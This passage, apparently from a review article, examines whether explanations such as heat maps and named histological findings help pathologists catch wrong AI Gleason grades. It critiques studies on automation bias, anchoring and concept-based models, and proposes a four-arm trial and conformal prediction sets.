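That preference creates a problem for developers, because pathologists can easily read their own expectations into the format that feels most natural to them. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023), a review that shares eight authors with the Evans study, warns that ambiguous explanations can feed confirmation bias. For example, a pathologist who already suspects cribriform glands might see red over them on a heat map and assume that the model found cribriform glands too. The review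 *Decoding pathology* also lists confirmation bias as a risk in any evaluation of heat maps.

The preference may not carry over to Gleason grading. A Ki-67 result is a count of stained nuclei, so an overlay that marks each counted nucleus explains nearly all of it. A heat map over fused glands, however, does not name the finding. Some of the examples were also mock-ups. Evans and colleagues imitated the counterfactual images with a morphing tool and made most of the other graphics in an image editor. The participants were therefore judging how a type of explanation looks and what it is meant to offer, not how well it accounts for a working model's output.

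Newer rating studies mostly compare one kind of highlighting with another. Dad and colleagues had five pathologists rate explanations for 150 patches of tissue. For diagnostic relevance, HiGATE's maps of influential cells and regions scored 4.1 out of 5, Grad-CAM scored 2.6, and GNNExplainer, a method for models that represent tissue as a network, scored 2.1. All three methods highlight parts of the tissue without naming a clinical finding.

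The same study tested faithfulness by removing parts of the network and checking whether accuracy fell most for the parts that each method had marked as important. HiGATE did best again, with a correlation of 0.82. But GNNExplainer, which the pathologists had rated lowest, did at least as well (0.51) as Grad-CAM (0.47). Da Silva's comparison of heat maps showed a similar mismatch between plausibility and faithfulness.

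It is still hard to find studies in which pathologists grade with named findings and with heat maps, then compare the two. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a review from December 2025, recommends adding concept scores in the pathologist's own vocabulary to heat maps, and judging explanations partly by whether clinicians make better decisions faster. Adding concept scores is sensible, but whether they improve and speed up clinicians' decisions still needs to be tested.

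### Named criteria and heat maps in one tool

An older study of meningioma grading comes closest to such a comparison, because its participants used both. In *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2020) interviewed four experienced pathologists, then built their tool around the World Health Organization's grading criteria.

xPath suggests a grade and points an arrow at the criterion that decided it, for example the mitotic count. The pathologist can click through from the criterion to the pieces of tissue that contributed to it, and from each piece to its place on the slide. A heat map shows which part of the piece the model responded to. The pathologist can approve or decline each piece of evidence, or mark it as uncertain.

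Twelve people from three American medical centres, eight of them still in residency, tried xPath. Each graded one case in an ordinary slide viewer without AI and one to four cases with xPath. The cases were smaller than real ones to fit into a session of about an hour. A neuropathologist's grades were the reference.

| | Ordinary viewer | xPath |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 7 of 12 | 17 of 20 |
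| Average time per case | 5 min 56 s | 7 min 13 s |
| Fit with existing workflow (out of 7) | 4.17 | 5.91 |
| Willingness to use it in future (out of 7) | 3.75 | 6.42 |

All 12 participants preferred xPath, nine of them "totally". They rated its explainability 5.58 out of 7 on average. They reported that grading took much less effort with xPath, even though each case took over a minute longer. Gu and colleagues attribute the extra time to checking the AI's evidence in addition to the usual examination.

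The difference in correct grades is less certain than it looks. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.12 for these counts, and even this result treats several grades by the same person as independent. The study also had no group that used the AI without explanations, so any improvement could come from the model's suggestions alone.

All three wrong grades with xPath occurred because the participants spent most of their effort on the evidence the tool had selected and overlooked features it had missed. "I got caught up in looking at the boxes," one of them said. Traceable evidence received high ratings, but it also drew attention away from the rest of the slide.

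Participants could generally follow how the evidence for each criterion led to the suggested grade, and one compared the tool to a first-year resident who marks everything. Their comments on the heat maps were more mixed. Two participants found the maps hard to interpret, especially when the colour was scattered over the whole piece of tissue, while another could usually tell which area a map was highlighting. In some cases, the map mainly highlighted the wrong area.

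Gu and colleagues conclude that showing the location of a possible mitosis may not be enough, and suggest that future systems should also give the reason, for example that the cell has a jagged boundary. This supports naming findings, but the evidence is only an impression from interviews. The criteria and the heat maps served different purposes in the tool, and nobody tested one without the other.

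### Would a pathologist name the same findings?

Researchers can avoid relying on opinions by having pathologists list their own findings and comparing that list with the model's. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, did this with a model that separates tumour from normal tissue but does not grade tumours. One version of the model works on prostate biopsies from the PANDA challenge, and the other detects breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes.

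"Label-free" means that no expert labelled the training images with concepts. GPT-4o, a language model, proposed the concepts, and a pathologist refined the list. CONCH, the vision-language model, then scores how well each concept matches each patch of tissue. One part of the system picks the 20 most important patches on the slide, and another computes a weighted sum of their concept scores to reach a decision. Each concept's contribution to the output is therefore known exactly.

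The names are less certain to be right. In an early trial, CONCH matched "fibrous tissue" to patches of fat. So Sun and colleagues had a pathologist look at five high-scoring patches for every concept, and removed the concepts that didn't match their patches. The final lists had 13 concepts for lymph nodes and 14 for the prostate.

Three pathologists then reviewed 10 slides from each dataset, including two per dataset that the model had misclassified. For each slide, they saw the model's classification, the 20 patches and the list of concepts, and chose the five most significant concepts. They did not see which concepts the model had relied on, so this could not influence their choices. This was a better safeguard than the GleasonXAI dataset had, because its annotators knew which pattern they had to explain.

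Agreement is the fraction of the five concepts on one list that also appear on the other. If the model and a pathologist have two concepts in common, it is 0.4. Sun and colleagues do not report the agreement expected by chance, but it can be calculated. If the model picked five of the 14 prostate concepts at random, each of the pathologist's choices would have a 5 in 14 chance of being among them, so the expected agreement would be about 0.36.

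| Slides | Model with each pathologist | Pathologists with each other | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node | 0.38, 0.53, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Prostate | 0.25, 0.38, 0.45 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.36 |

On the prostate slides, the model's average agreement with the pathologists was 0.36, the same as for a random choice. The pathologists agreed with one another more, at 0.49 on average, but that is still not far above chance. Agreement was higher for the lymph nodes, averaging 0.49 between the model and the pathologists and 0.62 among the pathologists.

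Sun and colleagues provide little evidence that their model names the findings a pathologist would name on the same slide of prostate tissue. They conclude that the model's concepts align with those pathologists use, noting that three of the five concepts it used most often for prostate tumours were also among the pathologists' five favourites. But two random selections of five from 14 concepts would share at least three about a fifth of the time.

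Some of the disagreement comes from the design. The lists contain near-synonyms, such as "large nuclei" and "enlarged nuclei", so two experts who saw the same thing could tick different entries. "Neoplastic cells" means tumour cells, which restates the diagnosis instead of justifying it. On slides without a tumour, the pathologists still had to choose five concepts from a list of mostly tumour features. Distinguishing cribriform from poorly formed glands is of little use in a model that only has to recognise cancer, so a grading model might have agreed with the pathologists more or less often.

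Even high agreement between a model and pathologists would show only that the model's explanations are plausible, since a program that always listed the five textbook findings for its grade could score well without analysing the slide. Agreement among pathologists themselves is about 0.5, which limits how well a model can score and makes it unclear which pathologist's list it should match.

### Can a pathologist predict what the model will do?

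If a model sometimes mistakes neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, for mitoses, a pathologist who understands this will expect it to overgrade an inflamed tumour. Researchers can test for such understanding by having one group of pathologists study the model's grades with explanations and another group study the grades alone. Both groups then predict the model's grades for new slides. If the explanations help pathologists understand the model, the first group should predict more accurately.

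The test needs slides that the model grades incorrectly. If the model grades 90 of 100 slides correctly, a pathologist who knows nothing about it can predict its grade on those 90 by choosing the correct grade every time. Only the 10 misgraded slides can show whether the explanations helped. The 10 slides in the Augsburg study would have been nearly useless for this test, because the AI graded them accurately.

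Neither the Augsburg study nor the xPath study included a prediction test, but the xPath interviews contain an example of what one might find. A participant noticed from the heat maps that the AI seemed to have counted neutrophils as mitoses in some areas. This is a specific, testable idea about the model that a rating from 1 to 7 would not have revealed. Gu and colleagues did not then ask whether this participant could predict where the AI would make the same mistake.

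Sun and colleagues also asked the three pathologists whether they agreed with the model's classification, based on the 20 patches it had selected. For each of the four misclassified slides, at least two of the pathologists were uncertain and wanted further examination. In one prostate case that the model had classified as a tumour, the patches showed only normal connective tissue.

The researchers take this as a sign that the explanations can help users identify failures. Any such help came from the selected patches, since the pathologists did not see the concept contributions. The paper doesn't report how often the pathologists were uncertain about the 16 slides that the model had classified correctly, so it's impossible to tell whether they recognised the errors or were just cautious about judging a slide from 20 patches.

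Tests of understanding are rare in medical imaging more generally. Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 20 studies of AI used outside specialist departments, for example with handheld ultrasound or in mobile X-ray vans. They recorded how far each study had gone with explanations:

| Furthest step | Studies |
|---|---|
| Did not mention explainability | 15 |
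| Used explanations during development only | 3 |
| Showed explanations to clinical users | 2 |
| Tested whether users understood them | 0 |
| Tested whether they influenced decisions | 0 |

Two of the studies showed explanations to users. In one, radiologists in a tuberculosis programme in India were given heat maps of chest X-rays. In the other, health workers in Madagascar were given boxes around suspected parasites, with confidence scores. Both studies could have included a few questions about what the users thought the markings meant.

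The review excluded pathology laboratories, so its counts of zero do not cover studies on tumour grading. It also included only systems that researchers had tried in real point-of-care settings, where explanation was rarely the main interest. But users in these settings are the least likely to have specialist knowledge to rely on.

Plass and colleagues recommend interfaces that let pathologists ask "what if" questions, which would also make it easier to test how well pathologists understand the model. A pathologist could predict how the grade would change if the model no longer counted a group of glands as cribriform, then make the change and check. After 20 or 30 predictions, the software would have a record of how well the pathologist predicts the model's grades, including cases where both are wrong about the tissue.

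## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong grades?

A pathologist who can predict a model's mistakes still has to overrule them when grading a real biopsy. An explanation is useful if it makes clinicians more likely to reject wrong advice or accept correct advice, without making them equally worse at the other. Overall accuracy does not separate these two effects.

Suppose a pathologist grades 100 biopsies alone and gets 80 right, then grades them again with a model's advice. The table compares two invented versions of the model, one that shows only a grade and one that also explains it.

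| Grade alone | Grade with advice | Grade only | Grade and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76 | 79 |
| wrong | right | 12 | 9 |
| right | wrong | 4 | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | 8 | 11 |
| **Total right with advice** | | **88** | **88** |

Both versions raise accuracy from 80% to 88%, but the version without an explanation leads the pathologist to abandon four correct grades. The explanation reduces that to one, but it also makes the pathologist more sceptical of good advice, so the pathologist corrects three fewer mistakes. Researchers who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

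Some experiments cannot measure whether people reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation that simply made people follow advice more often would look like an improvement.

### Automation bias and anchoring in pathology

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience.

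The participants estimated the tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a tissue sample that belong to the tumour. Laboratories need this figure before genetic testing, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative result. It is not a grade, but pathologists usually judge it by eye, as they do the proportion of pattern 4, and they often disagree about it.

Each participant assessed 20 images of breast and bowel cancer without AI help, then assessed them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The AI, a real cell detector, was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

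The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers then counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, participants had switched to the AI's side of this cut-off. These switches corrected 29 wrong answers but overturned 38 right ones, so following the AI across the cut-off did slightly more harm than good.

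Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 overturned answers, out of 560 estimates, as an automation bias rate of 7%. That understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because for many of the 560 the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. But the AI may not have caused all 38, since pathologists can change their minds on a second look and no group repeated the task without AI.

Time pressure did not make these errors more common. There were 19 among the 280 estimates made with a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. But the overturned answers were further from the truth under time pressure, missing it by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. There were too few cases to test this difference statistically.

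They also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on later estimates. If $I$ is the participant's estimate alone, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the final one, reliance on the AI is

$$R=\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

A pathologist who estimates 20% alone, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of $10/(10+10)=0.5$. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the experiment, gives higher averages for the overturned answers, 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

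The formula doesn't account for the direction of a change. If the same pathologist moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI, reliance would still be 0.25, so ordinary inconsistency in pathologists' estimates raises the average. A regression that accounts for direction gave a weight of 0.55 to the participants' own estimates and 0.44 to the AI's.

The average of two independent estimates is often better than either, so moving about halfway towards advice is not necessarily a bias. Worryingly, participants also moved towards the AI's number when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

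More experienced participants relied on the AI less. In the researchers' statistical model, reliance was about 0.18 lower for people with over 15 years' experience than for those with under five, but only two participants had under five years' experience. Participants also relied on the AI slightly less when they had been confident in their unaided estimate, though this was only borderline significant (p = 0.050). However, the more confident they were in an AI-aided estimate, the more they had relied on the AI. Confidence averaged 3.6 out of 5 with AI and 3.3 without.

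All of the AI's advice came with explanations, in the form of typical examples and marks on the cells it had detected. Experts overturned correct answers even though they could see which cells the software had counted. Because nobody received the estimates without explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations made such errors more or less common. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the examples may have increased experts' trust in the AI, and therefore their reliance on it.

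### When the model repeats the pathologist's mistake

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a trial that measured how often pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for a model's wrong one. Eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, and the researchers randomised which reading came first. The four tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue and identifying where a metastasis came from, but not grading. The software displayed its prediction, and the researchers left confidence estimates and location cues to future studies.

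Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, with larger gains for junior pathologists (12.5 percentage points) than for senior ones (4.4). Agreement among pathologists (Fleiss' kappa) also rose, from 0.55 to 0.76, but pathologists who all see the same prediction tend to agree more whether or not it is right.

Of the 5,264 pairs of readings, 477 were wrong without AI and right with it, and 32 were right without AI and wrong with it. In 12 of those 32, the pathologist had adopted the model's wrong answer. Those 12 are only 0.2% of all pairs, but the model was wrong in just 120 pairs, and the unaided diagnosis was correct in at most 39 of these. So when the model was wrong and the unaided diagnosis was right, pathologists adopted the model's answer at least three times in ten. They were not always changing a correct diagnosis they had already made, because some read the case with AI first.

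In 93 of the 120 readings, the final diagnosis matched the model's mistake. Guo and colleagues describe this as pathologists adopting the wrong label 77.5% of the time. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist was also wrong without AI, so most of the matches came from cases that were difficult for both the model and the pathologist.

Pathologists more often made the opposite error, giving a wrong final diagnosis in more than 300 readings where the model had displayed the right one. In this trial, an explanation that persuaded pathologists to accept correct advice could have prevented more errors than one that exposed every wrong prediction. The balance would differ for a less accurate model, or for the same model at a hospital where it performs worse.

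When a model repeats a pathologist's mistake, the pathologist has little reason to look again. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested 28 experts for this form of confirmation bias, also using tumour cell percentages. When the AI's number was close to an expert's mistaken first estimate, the expert tended to follow the AI more closely. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, time pressure weakened this effect, although it increased reliance on the AI overall. They also cite a study of recurring ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed. Such cases made up two-thirds of the study's errors.

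### AI assistance in routine Gleason grading

*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) covered 130 consecutive cases at two Dutch hospitals. One of three specialists in urological pathology graded each set of biopsy tissue without AI, then graded it again after seeing the output of Paige Prostate Suite, a commercial product.

The specialists found tumour in 182 of the 283 samples. With AI, they changed the Grade Group in 30 of the 182 (16.5%), by one group in 24 samples and by two in the other six. Eleven of the changes were between Grade Groups 1 and 2. The specialists also became more confident in their grading.

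The study's design can't support its conclusion that AI assistance may help ensure more accurate patient management, because the reference standard was the specialist's own unaided grade. Any change from that grade counts as a disagreement, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. An independent panel could determine how many of the changes were improvements by grading the 30 changed samples without knowing which grade came first.

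The study also doesn't show that explanations caused any of the changes, because it didn't compare explained advice with unexplained advice. Clinicians may have made some of the changes because they looked at the tissue twice.

### The same advice with and without named findings

The best evidence on named findings comes from skin cancer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The model is a concept bottleneck model with a fixed rule: it predicts features that dermatologists already use, such as white lines or black dots at the edge of the lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two.

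In the first of the study's three phases, clinicians diagnosed the photographs without the model's help. In the second, they saw the model's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw the model's confidence and the features behind the diagnosis, outlined on the photograph. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for melanomas and for moles. The last two columns cover all 116 participants.

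| | Alone | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone clearly helped. Adding the findings raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Yet the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%.

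Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). This increase could be due to chance, but a substantial reduction is unlikely, since even the favourable end of the interval is a drop of only about one point.

The clinicians trusted the model about equally whether it displayed high or low certainty, with average ratings of 6.95 and 6.96 out of 10. When both the clinician and the model diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if they had chosen the same features (a correlation of 0.23), as one would expect if people judge an explanation by its plausibility.

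Clinicians with more experience of these photographs gained slightly more from the findings. Those who rarely worked with them were most accurate when they saw only the diagnosis, and lost the most accuracy when they also saw the findings. Explanations in expert vocabulary may therefore be least useful to beginners, which is a reason to be cautious about using GleasonXAI to train young pathologists.

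A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It used a more accurate model, displayed only the model's most confident explanation and no longer asked participants to rate their trust and confidence. Balanced accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Experience made no difference this time.

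The gain is small. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 photographs, so one extra correct answer raised accuracy by 6.25 percentage points, and the average improvement was less than half a correct answer per person. The phase with explanations always came second, at least two weeks later, and used the same photographs. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence from radiology that doctors remember medical images poorly, but practice with the task could still account for part of the gain. Giving half of the participants the explanations first would have controlled for this.

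The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements and found that they looked more closely when they disagreed with the model. Without explanations, their eyes paused at an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. But for photographs that the model got wrong, the number of points did not differ significantly between the phases with and without explanations, so the explanations did not clearly draw more attention to the model's mistakes.

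### Deliberately biased advice

Real models may make too few mistakes for researchers to learn much about how clinicians respond to those mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues therefore deliberately gave some models a systematic bias in their 2023 study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without them. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

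Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy to 11.3 points below baseline, and explanations did not mitigate this harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted parts of an image and showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Such explanations can reveal a model's flaw without helping clinicians avoid the error.

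This experiment is strong evidence against relying on highlighted images to catch wrong advice, but it didn't test explanations that name findings. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone on a chest X-ray has to work out what the model inferred from it and why that is irrelevant. An explanation such as "pneumonia, because of low bone density" would make the bad reason much easier to recognise. The experiment doesn't show whether clinicians would then reject the diagnosis.

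Other experiments also found that explanations added little benefit beyond the advice itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

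*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how AI suggestions affected the drug doses chosen by 86 intensive care doctors. The suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but explaining them with a simple list of the most important factors did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations affected their prescriptions. Preference ratings like those in the Augsburg study may therefore be weak evidence of how pathologists would grade.

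### Why named findings might or might not help

A named finding helps pathologists catch a wrong grade most when the finding is clearly absent from the image. Suppose a model grades a patch as pattern 5 because of comedonecrosis, but the space it outlines contains secretions and no dead cells. A pathologist can see that the stated reason is false and grade the patch by the ordinary criteria. A heat map would highlight the same space without naming comedonecrosis, so the pathologist would have no stated reason to check.

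An explanation that names a feature the tissue doesn't have could also help a pathologist notice a mistake that they and the model both made. If both wrongly grade a biopsy as pattern 4, their agreement seems to confirm the grade. A label of "cribriform glands" on tissue that has none would be a reason to look again.

Many grading errors are less obvious. The model and the pathologist may both mistake tangentially cut pattern 3 glands for poorly formed ones, so the label will seem right. If the model misses a finding, every label it shows can still be correct. For example, xPath users overlooked features that the tool had not marked.

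Familiar terms may also lead clinicians to agree with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts reviewed an AI's labels for mitoses, a named finding with a visible location. The experts failed to reject a significant number of false labels that the researchers had planted. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of decisions about admitting cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used an AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, but did not change their minds when the explanations contradicted those decisions.

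More specific explanations can increase both clinicians' accuracy and their agreement with the AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study in which radiologists saw either features in the image at hand or comparisons with typical examples. Those who saw the features were more accurate but also more receptive to the AI's advice. Being more receptive helps when the advice is right, so its overall value depends on how often the model is wrong.

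### Asking the clinician to commit first

Delaying the AI's advice until the clinician has recorded an answer can reduce over-reliance. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which users often deferred to wrong AI suggestions unless the interface included such a feature.

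Kraft and colleagues tested the timing of AI advice with eight professionals who mark brief arousals from sleep in overnight recordings. The AI helped either from the start or as a review after participants had finished their own marking, with or without explanations in each case. When the AI was used for review, advice with explanations improved the detection of individual events by about 30% compared with advice without them.

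This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, although it comes from only eight people and a task that didn't involve tissue. Both the explanations and the later review took more time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start, as a pathology department with a backlog probably would too.

Another drawback of committing to an answer is that people may then defend it. The specialists in the Dutch study recorded a grade before they saw the AI's output and still changed about one grade in six. But in the lung trial, pathologists were often wrong when the model was right, and making them more attached to a first answer could add to those errors.

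If the software names its findings, the pathologist can first commit to findings instead of a grade. The software could prompt the pathologist to mark the findings in a doubtful area, then show only where its own differ. If the pathologist has marked separate glands and the model has marked fused ones, the pathologist can check both against the tissue before choosing a grade or seeing the model's. A pathologist who has not yet chosen a grade has less reason to defend their first reading. The extra marking would take time, so a department might limit it to biopsies near a boundary that affects treatment, such as the one between Grade Groups 2 and 3.

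### A trial that would decide the matter

To test whether named findings help pathologists catch wrong grades, researchers could compare four versions of the same software on whole biopsies:

- the grade alone
- the grade with a heat map
- the grade with the findings the model detected, outlined on the tissue
- the grade with textbook findings that fit it, outlined on the tumour without regard to what the model detected

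The last version would test whether the words alone persuade pathologists. Each pathologist would see each biopsy only once, so nobody would grade one from memory. The researchers would rotate the versions so that each biopsy appeared in all four across the group and practice affected all versions equally.

The trial needs enough wrong advice. In the first melanoma study, clinicians rejected 37% of the model's wrong diagnoses when they saw no explanation. If $p_1$ is that share and $p_2$ is the share the researchers hope to reach with named findings, the number of wrongly graded readings needed per version, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is roughly

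$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For a rise from 37% to 52%, this gives 168. Twenty pathologists who each read ten wrongly graded biopsies per version would provide 200, which allows a little for readings by the same person not being independent. If the model were wrong only 2.3% of the time, as in the lung trial, the researchers would need over 7,000 readings per version to include that many errors. They would therefore have to select biopsies the model had graded wrongly and mix them with correctly graded ones, so that perhaps ten in every 50 were wrong. The errors should be the model's own, because invented ones might be easier to spot.

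A panel of specialists would set the reference grade. The researchers would need to analyze biopsies separately when the panel disagreed, because without an agreed grade nobody can say whether a pathologist was right to reject the model's grade. They would report separately how often pathologists accepted correct grades and how often they rejected wrong ones, along with the time per biopsy.

If pathologists rejected more wrong grades when shown the model's real findings than when shown the grade alone, and accepted as many correct ones, the findings would have helped them catch errors. If they agreed with wrong grades just as often when shown the textbook findings as when shown the real ones, they would be responding to the vocabulary and not checking it against the tissue.

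## Where do model evidence and clinical criteria fail to match?

Specialists can often agree on the grade of a biopsy without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, three specialists may all call a patch pattern 4, while two see poorly formed glands and one sees cribriform glands. If software labels the patch "poorly formed glands", the specialist who saw cribriform glands will accept the grade but reject the explanation.

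### Agreement on the grade but not the finding

This disagreement can matter more to the patient than the grade. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (2026), a review, reports that the 2026 European guideline limits active surveillance to men without cribriform glands. Yet specialists often disagree about whether these glands are present. In *Finding Holes*, nine specialists had average kappas with one another ranging from 0.35 to 0.62, while the study's model averaged 0.66. The model's higher average doesn't prove that it was right more often, because a rater whose threshold is in the middle of the group will agree with more of its members.

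The best reply is to show the spread of opinion. Mittmann and colleagues, whose annotators also agreed less on findings than on patterns, suggest adapting a technique called conformal prediction, which displays a set of labels instead of one. A simple version for patches of tissue has three steps:

1. The developer takes 99 labelled patches that the model has not trained on, and notes the probability the model gave to the label an expert chose for each.
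2. The developer sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, say 0.25.
3. For a new patch, the software displays every finding with a probability of at least 0.25.

If the new patches resemble the 99, the displayed set will include the expert's label at least 90% of the time on average. A patch with 0.45 for poorly formed glands, 0.30 for cribriform glands and 0.15 for individual glands would get the first two labels. Both belong to pattern 4, so the pathologist can see that the pattern is fairly certain but the specific finding is not. If the set instead contained individual glands and poorly formed glands, the pattern itself would be uncertain.

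The 90% guarantee is an average over all tissue, so the software could miss a rare finding such as comedonecrosis nearly every time and still meet it. Setting a separate threshold for each finding would fix this, but the developer would need enough labelled examples of the rare ones. The guarantee also stops holding when a hospital changes its scanner. And because experts disagree, the set covers what one of them would probably say, which isn't always what the tissue contains.

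A simpler option is to let the software label a case "borderline". The reference pathologists for *Finding Holes* marked cases that looked cribriform but did not fully meet the criteria, and the paper counted these as negative in its main analyses. A pathologist would probably want to know about them, since a borderline case is a good reason to ask a colleague.

### The same score for 10% and 45%

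Prostate biopsies with 10% and 45% pattern 4 both score 3+4=7. An explanation that only names poorly formed glands would also be the same for both, although the patients may face different risks. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders (2025), in *Current grading of prostate cancer*, cite a study of more than 12,000 surgically removed prostates in which the risk of PSA rising again after surgery increased gradually with the amount of pattern 4 in the tumour.

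A much smaller study, *Gleason Pattern 4 Burden and Adverse Pathology in ISUP Grade Group 2 Prostate Cancer* (Trilla, 2026), analysed 127 men who had surgery and whose biopsies showed no cribriform glands. In 39 of them, the removed prostate had a higher grade than the biopsy or the cancer had grown beyond the prostate. The odds of this were about 2.5 times as high if at least 10% of the biopsy tumour was pattern 4 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.54). The percentage of pattern 4 did not predict recurrence, but the cancer recurred in only 23 men during an average follow-up of less than three years.

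Percentages look less important in the study with the longest follow-up. In *Rethinking Gleason pattern quantification in predicting metastasis*, Kroon, Remmers and colleagues (2025) followed 1,881 Dutch men for up to 20 years, and 154 of them developed metastases. One pathologist reviewed all the biopsies. The researchers started with a model based on tumour stage, PSA and the share of biopsy cores with cancer, then added other information. The table gives the c-index, for which 0.5 is chance. "Cribriform status" includes intraductal carcinoma, a similar-looking growth inside the ducts.

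| Added to the basic model | Without cribriform status | With cribriform status |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Grade Group | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Length of each pattern in millimetres | 0.834 | 0.848 |
| Percentage of patterns 4 and 5 | 0.835 | 0.848 |

Knowing whether cribriform or intraductal cancer was present improved the prediction more than any measure of quantity. Once the model included that information, the percentages added only 0.001. For predicting metastasis, identifying these cancers may matter more than measuring the pattern precisely. Kroon and colleagues still recommend reporting the amount of pattern 4 in biopsies that score 7, because it seems to matter for other outcomes. Their biopsies date from 1993 to 2007, before doctors used MRI to choose where to sample.

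A second problem with percentages is that the amount of pattern 3 changes the grade, even though the study found it had no clear effect on metastasis after accounting for the amounts of patterns 4 and 5. In one of the study's examples, a 4 mm tumour that is 60% pattern 4 contains 2.4 mm of it and is in Grade Group 3. A 12 mm tumour that is 40% pattern 4 contains twice as much, 4.8 mm, but is in Grade Group 2 because pattern 3 makes up a larger share of the tumour.

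The percentage of Gleason pattern 4 in a set of prostate biopsies is ambiguous. *Comparison of highest and overall percentage Gleason pattern 4 in prostate cancer biopsies* (Kroon, Leeuwenburgh and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidelines don't specify whether to use the highest percentage in any one core or the overall percentage across all cores. If one core has 10 mm of tumour with 5% pattern 4 and another has 2 mm with 45%, the highest percentage is 45% and the overall percentage is about 12%.

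Software that outlines findings has already measured their area, so it can display both percentages and the length in millimetres, each with its definition. A developer could also replace the grade's steps with a continuous score. The Martini-Klinik in Hamburg has developed one called the IQ-Gleason, which runs from 0 for pure pattern 3 to 117.5 for pure pattern 5.

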